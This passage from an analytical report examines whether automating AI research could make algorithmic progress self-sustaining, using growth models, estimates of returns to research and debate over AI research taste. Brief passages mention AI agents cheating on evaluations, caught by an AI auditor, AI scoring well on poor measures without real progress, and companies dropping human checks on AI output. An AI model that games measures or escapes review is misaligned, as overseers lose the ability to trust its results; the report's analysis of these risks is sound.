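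The first result also depends on the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across their checks, but fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress when the value is below 1, as 0.89 is. The second version gives values between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the checks. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

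Past progress is some reason to doubt that σ is near zero. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, while the supply of chips has grown 3.3-fold. If a company's experiment compute grew in line with the supply of chips, the number of experiments it could run at the size of its largest models fell by between a sixth and a third each year. Progress should have slowed if it depended only on those experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as smooth and steady. Researchers must have learned more from each large experiment or from small ones.

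The recent acceleration could narrow the range for σ further. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.55, even unlimited labour can't make algorithms improve more than 2.2 times as fast, which limits overall progress to 1.8 times its original pace. If AI labour alone has doubled the pace of overall progress at Anthropic, σ must be above 0.53. If extra compute caused much of the acceleration, we can infer little about σ from it.

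An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gain from increasing both equals the product of the separate gains. At σ = 0.5, the gain from doubling both is only about 12% larger than that product, a difference a survey would probably miss. For tenfold increases it would be three times the product, so managers should be asked about those too. (This assumes that ten times the staff supplies ten times the labour.) Companies could also help by publishing more data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate their compute, and includes a first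 snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Researchers usually test an idea by training several small models, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating to the larger model they hope to improve. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that further research could improve these predictions. If extrapolation works well enough, a large automated workforce could make rapid progress with the chips it has.

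Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of the largest model is accurate enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But this doesn't change σ. When the largest models grow tenfold, experiments at a thousandth of their size also grow tenfold, and the company needs ten times the compute to run as many as before. To escape the limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that their experiments could keep shrinking relative to the final model. AI might help with that, but nobody has measured how much.

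Small experiments can also miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold a year in the largest ones. Over three years, those rates compound to 3.4-fold and 16-fold. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so someone who had tested it only on small models might have given up on it.

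Some improvements don't need large experiments. Engineers can check within minutes whether new code makes a finished model run faster, whereas testing a new model design may need a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little time and compute, and warn that this could produce a spurt of progress followed by a slowdown. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible code can only double the speed. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI removes almost all the compute needed for one, overall efficiency only about doubles, and further progress has to come from the other process.

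### The time it takes to train a model

Even a company with unlimited labour and plenty of experiment compute has to train its next model. With three-month training runs, it can train at most four models in succession each year. If research becomes ten times faster, researchers make as much progress during one run as they used to make in two and a half years. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, it would rise about 16-fold during the run, and the model in training would miss most of that gain.

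The company could train for less time. On the same chips, a one-month run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run, so algorithms have to be three times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. That efficiency gain used to take a year of research, but at ten times the speed it takes about five weeks. After the full 16-fold gain, the company could match the old model in six days. To surpass it, the company would have to train for longer or wait for still better algorithms. These estimates assume that the new algorithms help as much in short runs as in long ones.

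Chan and colleagues also suggest repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, instead of starting again each time. This probably works better for adding skills and improving tool use than for changing the model's basic design, which usually requires a new run. They found no direct evidence of how much training time limits progress, and they consider it unclear how much either workaround could help.

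## When the speed-up feeds on itself

The calculations so far have taken AI's uplift as given, but the uplift depends on how good the AI is, and faster research produces better AI. Each improvement also uses up easy ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if the increase in research speed outweighs the increase in work.

The company described earlier has 100 researchers, who need 100 researcher-years to double algorithmic efficiency and 150 to double it again. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the first four doublings take 12, 18, 27 and 41 months without AI. The table shows what could happen after AI doubles the staff's productivity, ignoring limits on compute.

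| Case | What happens to AI's uplift | Uplift during four successive doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off uplift that fades | It stays the same | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 |
| Uplift that has to keep growing | People raise it from outside, just enough to hold the pace | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Steady exponential progress | Each doubling of efficiency raises it 1.5-fold | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
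| Self-sustaining acceleration | Each doubling of efficiency raises it twofold | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 |

The middle two cases have the same numbers but different causes. In the second, the company might be buying more and more chips to run AI workers. If it stops adding chips, the next doubling takes 9 months. In the third, better algorithms raise the uplift without any outside help, so the pace holds. You can't tell from a record of steady progress which case a company is in. Cotra's estimate that AI's uplift must reach about 10 to hold a doubled pace also doesn't specify where the extra uplift would come from.

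### The condition after full automation

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let S be algorithmic efficiency and Q the cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that anyone has put into improving it. Forecasters usually assume that

S = Q^r

Here r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times S doubles when Q doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling the total research effort to date makes algorithms 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient.

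When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The amount of research per month, Q′, is therefore proportional to S. The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of Q:

S′/S = r × Q′/Q

Replacing Q′ with a multiple of S, and Q with S^(1/r), gives

S′/S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

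At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so progress gradually slows. If the first doubling takes three months, the next three take 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0 months. At r = 1.5 the factor is 0.79, and the next three doublings take 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes three months.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, which is 2.4 times at r = 0.8 and 1.6 times at r = 1.5. The automated workforce also doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the work needed grows by less than a factor of two, which happens when r is above 1. In the imaginary company, the work grows 1.5-fold each time, which corresponds to an r of 1.7.

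Duplicated work changes the speed but not the threshold. If λ = 0.5, the factors 1.19 and 0.79 become 1.09 and 0.89. (This assumes that r comes from past data, which already include the effects of duplication.)

A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's compute could support a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example in which this jump cuts the time AI software takes to first double to one month. With r at 0.7, each doubling in their example takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

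Taken literally, values of r above 1 imply that efficiency becomes infinite within a finite time. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling of three months, the doubling times add up to only 14.5 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces this result to an assumption about how long an improvement takes to go once round the loop. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, progress can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite on a finite date. For example, if every new generation of AI needs at least a week of training, the formula fails once doublings take less than about a week.

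### Estimates of r

Forecasters estimate r from research people have already done, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In one of Eth and Davidson's rougher examples, the typical computer algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4.

Eth and Davidson put more weight on Epoch AI's estimates of r for particular fields. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, and 0.8 for computer chess. They then adjust upwards, because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and entirely new capabilities. They think each of these could double r, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. The top of that range depends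 heavily on the adjustments, which are rough judgements.

Another problem is that the image recognition figure measures the cost of training a model, while the derivation needs the cost of running one, because the number of automated researchers depends on it. Eth and Davidson point to an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which the two improved at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 16 and 15 months. It isn't clear that this holds for today's language models.

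Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation.

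The pace rises with S^(1 − 1/r), so a tenfold increase in pace requires algorithms to become about 130 times as efficient at r = 1.9, 1,000 times at r = 1.5 and a million times at r = 1.2. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is some precedent for the first two, although compute was also growing throughout that time. There is no precedent for a millionfold gain.

Ho and Whitfill point out problems with their own data and model. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature taken from computer vision. They think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including outside research would probably raise r. They also had only average rates of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress. The underlying model describes economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but after full automation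 it might grow by orders of magnitude. The model also treats better AI as more AI workers, although nobody knows how many extra researchers one cleverer researcher is worth.

The second approach uses OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. That puts r at 0.96, just below the threshold.

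All these estimates have a bigger problem, which is that companies used to add compute along with researchers, but on a fixed stock of chips only the labour grows. If labour has one-third of the weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r must be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. With Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55, the original r would have to exceed 1.8 for the adjusted value to stay above 1, and only the top of the 1.2 to 1.9 range does.

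Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed for a useful experiment halves whenever efficiency doubles, a fixed stock of chips supports twice as many experiments, and the threshold for r goes back to 1. This argument fails if useful experiments have to stay close in size to the largest training runs, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether they do. Because the threshold depends on this unresolved question, an r of 1.2 to 1.9 is weak evidence that full automation would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, though it is better evidence that diminishing returns alone wouldn't prevent it.

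### When people still do part of the research

Companies are nowhere near full automation, so a condition that applies before then is more useful for now. Cunningham and colleagues derive one from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly make further discoveries easier or harder. In the second, which they call the core loop, better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and more capable AI makes discoveries faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1:

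direct effect + (effect of capabilities on discovery × effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

The threshold is 1 because efficiency has to improve by larger and larger percentages. If algorithms are 1% more efficient and the absolute rate of improvement is also 1% higher, the percentage growth rate hasn't changed.

In the special case of full automation, the direct effect is 1 − 1/r and the core loop has a strength of 1, because 1% more efficiency means 1% more automated researchers. At r = 1.5, their sum is 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, and progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, it is −0.25 + 1 = 0.75, and progress fizzles out, so full automation is not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

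Full automation isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises total research effort by e%, with people still doing some of the work. The condition becomes r × e > 1, so at r = 1.5 any e above about 0.67 is enough. For example, if the share of research that people do falls from 50% to 25% and then to 12.5% as efficiency doubles twice, Amdahl's law gives an AI speed-up that rises from 2 to 4 to 8. Research effort doubles with each doubling of efficiency, as it would after full automation, even though people are still doing some of the work.

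If the last 12.5% then proves impossible to automate, e falls towards zero and the acceleration ends. Partial automation can therefore sustain an acceleration only while it keeps spreading to new tasks, or while AI's output can substitute for the human part. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others, which similarly finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware could in principle produce an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks would be hard to automate.

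More feedback loops can be added to the sum. For example, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. This loop doesn't count towards self-sustaining acceleration as defined here, which assumes a fixed stock of chips, but it could still speed up real progress.

In another loop, models become cheaper to run, so a company can afford more AI labour, which may find ways to make them cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak at present. They cite a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

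### How strong is the loop now?

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They split the condition into three factors:

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They estimate the first factor from recent growth. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1. For the third factor, they use the relationship between ECI scores and training compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Increasing compute 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural log scale, adds about 6.5 points. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

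One point is the difference between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and a 15% gain per point compounds to roughly twice the research effort, which is what the fully automated case requires at r = 1.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity uplift in the Mythos Preview report. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a 12-fold uplift.

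Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that labour is only one input to research. The fourfold figure also comes from a different model than the 16-point gain. The table shows the result for smaller uplifts from earlier estimates. Its last three rows convert serial uplift into research effort using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. The last two columns show how many times stronger the core loop would have to be, so a number below 1 means it is already strong enough.

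| Assumed effect of AI over the 16 points | Extra research effort per ECI point | Strengthening needed if algorithmic efficiency triples each year | Strengthening needed if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort rises fourfold | 9% | 1.8 times | 0.8 times |
| Serial uplift of 4 | 5% | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Serial uplift of 2.5 (Kwa's central guess) | 3% | 4.9 times | 2.3 times |
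| Serial uplift of 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.5% | 10 times | 4.9 times |

The last column uses the higher of the two estimates of algorithmic progress mentioned earlier, which raises r to 2.1 if research effort still triples each year. This reverses the conclusion in the first row. Under the more realistic assumptions about uplift, the loop is still too weak by a factor of 1.5 to 10.

Naam (2026), a technology writer, uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI worked fully autonomously. The bottom two rows of the table give the same range if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so the figure is reasonable for a modest uplift. Naam adds that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid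 a slowdown. This is the second case in the first table, where the uplift has to keep growing. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The best reply is that 9% and the lower figures are all averages over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose AI raised research effort 1.5-fold over the first eight points and then to fourfold over the next eight. The average is still 9% per point, but the recent figure is 13%, close to the threshold. If the true uplift is only 1.55, however, the recent figure would have to be several times the average to come that close, which is harder to believe.

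Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their conclusion isn't independent confirmation. A direct test would measure, for each new model, how much more research the same teams complete with it than with its predecessor.

### Why fast progress doesn't settle the question

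Naam also argued in his September post that there were no signs of acceleration. METR has since found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which weakens that argument. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. That share is well above Tadepalli's estimate. But even a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

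Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why, using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI reproduces itself if it leads to more than an equal further improvement in the next development cycle:

reproduction number = (research gain × share that survives development) / increase in difficulty

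Suppose one unit of capability could make research 12% more productive, but a quarter of that gain is lost because people can't check all the new results or the chips are busy, leaving 9%. If the same unit makes further progress 6% harder, the reproduction number is 9/6, or 1.5, and gains build on each other. If it makes further progress 15% harder, the number is 0.6 and successive gains shrink.

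In the simplest case, this condition is the same as the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, whose central figures imply a reproduction number of just under 0.6. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up research but also brings the harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number doesn't change. A company can therefore progress very quickly even if its reproduction number is below 1.

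A loop could also pass the threshold well before anyone noticed an acceleration. If the number is 1.05 and each development cycle takes six months, a gain grows by at most 5% every six months, which would be very hard to detect in benchmark scores. At 1.5, a gain could grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the company did, unless the cycle became shorter.

The feedback loop can work with people still involved. Its strength depends on how much of AI's contribution reaches the next model, and a team that checks results efficiently may preserve more of that contribution than a fully automated process whose work often fails. The loop can also span more than one company. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Their combined reproduction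 number is 1.1, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Estimates for a single company, including the calibration above, would leave out this effect.

A reproduction number above 1 may also be temporary. As researchers exhaust the ideas within one approach to AI, further progress gets harder and the number falls back below 1. A major new idea could raise it again. Burtsev's simulations illustrate these patterns but aren't forecasts, and nobody has measured their inputs directly.

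### Acceleration in what?

ECI measures capability as a single quantity, but the core loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. An AI might keep getting better at cutting the cost of training models without becoming much better at running a hospital or judging a legal dispute.

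The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate doesn't include broad capabilities. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to them. If each doubling of efficiency adds less to broad capability than the last, broad progress could slow down while efficiency accelerates.

Data are one possible reason. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics, coding and much of AI research, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks. In biology, feedback may come from slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

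Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow progress could still spread to other areas, for instance if AI working on benchmarks discovered how to learn new skills from far fewer examples. But progress may also be uneven within AI research. They suggest that agents could become very good at concrete optimisation but remain weak at "vision" or "taste", which would weaken the feedback loop if the next major improvement depended on those abilities.

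## Why human research judgement could limit the speed-up

Besides choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, researchers have to know when to give up on an idea. This takes the same taste, but I treat it separately because researchers learn so little from their mistakes about when to stop. The table uses the earlier example of a team that suspects its models learn too little from each page of text.

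| Decision | When it comes up | Example | How researchers find out if they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Before a project starts | Work on this problem over many others | After months or years, if ever |
| Designing an experiment | Before each run | Train two small models that differ in one respect | After hours or weeks, from the results |
| Interpreting a result | After each run | Decide whether a small difference is noise | After hours, by repeating a small run; after months, if the question is whether it holds in a much larger model |
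| Stopping | During and between runs | Drop the idea after three weak results | Rarely, because nobody finishes the abandoned project |

Small experiments give fast, clear feedback on how researchers design experiments and, in part, on how they interpret results. Researchers get the least feedback on how they choose problems. *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of notes for people learning to do research, points out that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. The feedback is also ambiguous, because a project on a good problem can fail through poor execution.

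Experts can't easily supply the missing answers either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Even for comparisons that researchers had discussed and felt confident about, it estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Time, quality and trust

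Suppose these decisions take up 10% of research work, people still make all of them, and AI does everything else instantly. Amdahl's law then caps the serial uplift at 10. If AI finishes experiments faster than people can review the results, the results wait in a queue.

With a labour exponent of 0.5 and fixed experiment compute, a serial uplift of 10 makes algorithms improve √10 (about 3.2) times as fast. The 10% share is only an illustration, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The last column assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress.

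| Judgement's share of research work | Highest possible serial uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

AI could ease this time limit by preparing clear summaries. If each decision then takes half as long, a 10% share becomes 5% and the cap doubles. A company can also hire more people to make decisions, but at λ = 0.5, doubling their number makes them only about 1.4 times as fast.

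Alternatively, the company can let AI decide. Nothing then waits for people, but progress depends on the quality of AI's choices. If they are only as good as people's, AI still speeds research up, but each experiment teaches no more than it used to. If they are worse, some of the compute goes to waste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI designs experiments, measure this by treating experimental taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so that a researcher with twice the taste gets the same result from half the compute. Taste (T) then enters the Cobb-Douglas function from earlier as

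speed of algorithmic progress = L^α × (T × E)^(1−α)

where T is 1 for people. Suppose that human decisions cap the serial uplift at 10, and that removing people raises it to 100. With α = 0.5, the company's algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast when people decide. If AI decides with only a quarter of their taste, they improve √(100 × 0.25), or 5, times as fast. Handing over the decisions pays off as long as AI has more than a tenth of human taste.

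That result depends on labour being a good substitute for compute. At σ = 0.5, progress is 1.8 times as fast if people choose the experiments, but falls to half its original speed if an AI with a quarter of their taste chooses them. Handing these choices to AI then makes progress faster than leaving them with people only if AI has at least 92% of human taste. If compute is the tighter constraint, as many forecasters suspect, companies have good reason to keep people in charge of experiments until AI's judgement is nearly as good as people's.

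Even then, people may want to check AI's decisions because they can't be sure how good those decisions are. If checking takes half as long as deciding did, a 10% share becomes 5% and the serial uplift can reach 20. If people check only one decision in five, the uplift can reach 100. Jaffe and Sherburn used a similar shortcut to catch cheating in their own test. An AI auditor examined every run, and people confirmed only the cases it flagged. This saves a lot of time, but people won't catch any cheating that the auditor fails to flag.

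A trust limit could also end suddenly, because a company can decide to stop checking AI's output. Participants at a workshop that CSET reported on said that researchers already find it hard to understand this output fully, and that competition would leave less time to review it. Companies might therefore drop the checks before they have evidence that the checks are unnecessary.

### How far experiments can replace taste

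If taste multiplies experiment compute, a company with poor taste can make up for it by running more experiments. Suppose one in 20 of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 100 of an AI's. If each test takes ten minutes on one chip, the researcher's ideas need about three hours of chip time per success and the AI's need about 17. A large company would hardly notice the difference. But if each test occupies a large cluster for two weeks, the researcher's ideas need about nine months per success and the AI's need nearly four years.

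Poor taste requires even more experiments when results are noisy. Suppose 5% of useless ideas look good by chance. Among the researcher's 20 ideas, about one useless idea passes along with the good one, compared with about five among the AI's 100. If tests take little compute, the company can repeat them for all six ideas that looked promising. A subtle improvement may need many repeats, because halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

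Extra chips also can't always save time. Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier applies to serial compute, meaning a sequence of experiments in which each can build on the last. A bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round but doesn't add rounds. If an improvement takes ten rounds of trial and error, each a week long, extra chips might not shorten the ten weeks, but a researcher who sees a more direct route might need only five.

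Ryan Greenblatt, who developed Redwood Research's formula, used AI agents for small safety research projects that might take a person between a day and a few weeks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), reports that the agents' poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. Greenblatt often got around it by having them do the work much more thoroughly, but this meant a lot of extra low-value work.

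This worked less well on an AI research task to improve something already well optimised. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which to investigate, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Running the same agent again may not help. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* summarises a METR model in which an agent is like a robot that can pick apples only from the lower branches. In March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of professional work. A second run would not add another week's worth, because the first had already found the improvements the agent could find. If this is right, a fixed taste multiplier is a good approximation only while AI can still find useful ideas,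 and after that, running more experiments cannot substitute for better taste.

### Reasons to expect a lasting bottleneck

Greenblatt thinks AI's taste is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. This may be because taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from practice in the same field, and doesn't yet transfer well between fields. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At that slower rate, a gap that would close in one year at the general rate would take two or three.

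Companies also can't easily train AI to use expensive resources well, because each practice attempt would cost as much as a real experiment. According to Greenblatt, an AI that used such resources more efficiently than the best human experts would have research taste at least as good as theirs, and in the spring that seemed at least several years away.

This argument supports a delay more than a permanent limit, since even slowly improving AI eventually catches up with people whose taste stays the same. It also rests largely on one person's experience with early 2026 models, and Greenblatt thought that faster pretraining progress during the year might quickly remove the obstacle. By October, Jaffe and Sherburn had found that the best model outperformed their human experts at designing small experiments. Greenblatt's concern now applies mainly to choosing problems and to experiments that are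 costly or hard to check.

Scarce feedback is a stronger reason to expect AI to lag in choosing problems. A company can partly make up for the scarcity by pooling records from all its projects, so that AI learns from far more decisions than any one researcher makes in a career. But the records don't show what abandoned projects would have achieved. Iyer also doubts that companies can build good practice environments for choosing ideas, because AI can't rediscover a field from the beginning when its training data already includes how the old ideas turned out.

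People may also overlook gradual improvement. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seemed to appear all at once, but the models' scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. AI's research ideas might be improving just as steadily without yet being useful. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covers one task with a known solution, and nobody can write such a list for an unexplored problem.

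The third argument for a lasting bottleneck is that AI rarely produces new ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that turned more than 90% of AI-generated pretraining ideas into working experiments, but concludes that generating effective ideas is still the main bottleneck. The system used models that are now about a year old. *rTaste* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated ideas had an advantage that disappeared once researchers carried them out, and other work showing that agents' ideas stay close to the papers the agents have read.

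Jaffe and Sherburn looked directly for invention and found no major component that was new to the literature in any submission, whether from AI or human experts. People apparently don't invent much when given a week or less and a single chip, so this result can't show that they are more inventive than AI. A test comparing the two would have to give people enough time and compute to come up with something new.

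### Reasons to expect AI to get past it

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI could improve itself without ideas that change the field, though more slowly. In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter Import AI, Clark argues that most progress comes from a routine cycle in which researchers take a system that works, make it larger, fix what breaks and make it larger again. Only occasionally does someone have an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text.

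Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If inspiration took 1% of researchers' time and AI did the rest instantly, the serial uplift could reach 100, and algorithms would improve ten times as fast with a labour exponent of 0.5. But inspiration may account for a much larger share of the progress than of the time.

Suppose routine work and new ideas each produce half of algorithmic progress. If AI makes routine work ten times faster but doesn't speed up new ideas, algorithms improve 5.5 times as fast. That assumes the two are independent. If routine work consists mostly of refining the latest big idea, AI will exhaust each idea ten times sooner and then have to wait for the next. Progress would speed up for a while, then fall back to the pace at which people have new ideas. Clark's argument is therefore convincing for the near term, but it doesn't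 show that routine work can sustain the speed-up indefinitely.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, goes further and treats recent progress in mathematics as a preview of what is coming in AI development. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI is starting to automate proofs but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without being able to do either. Mathematicians also care about understanding, whereas AI companies mostly care whether a method makes models better or cheaper, so solving well-defined problems should be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics.

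According to Patel, even the transformer may not have needed a radically new idea. Before 2017, many researchers already saw attention, the mechanism at its centre, as a way to process long texts and train in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent AI that knows the whole literature might find the next such advance by combining existing ideas. But this is easier to believe in hindsight, now that we know which of the many possible combinations worked.

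Success in mathematics may also carry over less well than Patel expects. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but the only conclusive test of a training method may be a large training run. According to a reply to Greenblatt under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI does well on huge software tasks not only because they are easy to check, but partly because they are easy to split up and delegate. Research that a team of newcomers couldn't divide among themselves might benefit less from AI.

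Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part of AI research is defining what to measure, because AI can find ways to score well on a poor measure without making real progress. Patel replies in a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that good measures exist. In pretraining, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that help on one measure often help elsewhere. The transformer, for example, spread from translation to generating text and images.

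Patel also describes a small study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than model designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This supports Clark's view that much of the work is routine.

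Patel's reply answers Wu's objection for pretraining, but it is weaker for research with a less clear goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of their tasks, models' efficiency roughly halved, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Even with good measures, researchers have to choose which idea to try next. The measures make a wrong choice easier to detect, but if the experiment needs a lot of time or compute, that choice still wastes it.

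Finally, companies might train AI to have better research taste. *TIGER* (2026) describes how Tong and colleagues used citations to train an AI judge to predict which research the scientific community prefers, then rewarded another model for ideas the judge rated highly. This gives AI thousands of examples to learn from instead of a few a year. But citations partly measure popularity, and a model trained on the judge's ratings may learn to propose ideas that sound promising rather than ideas that work.

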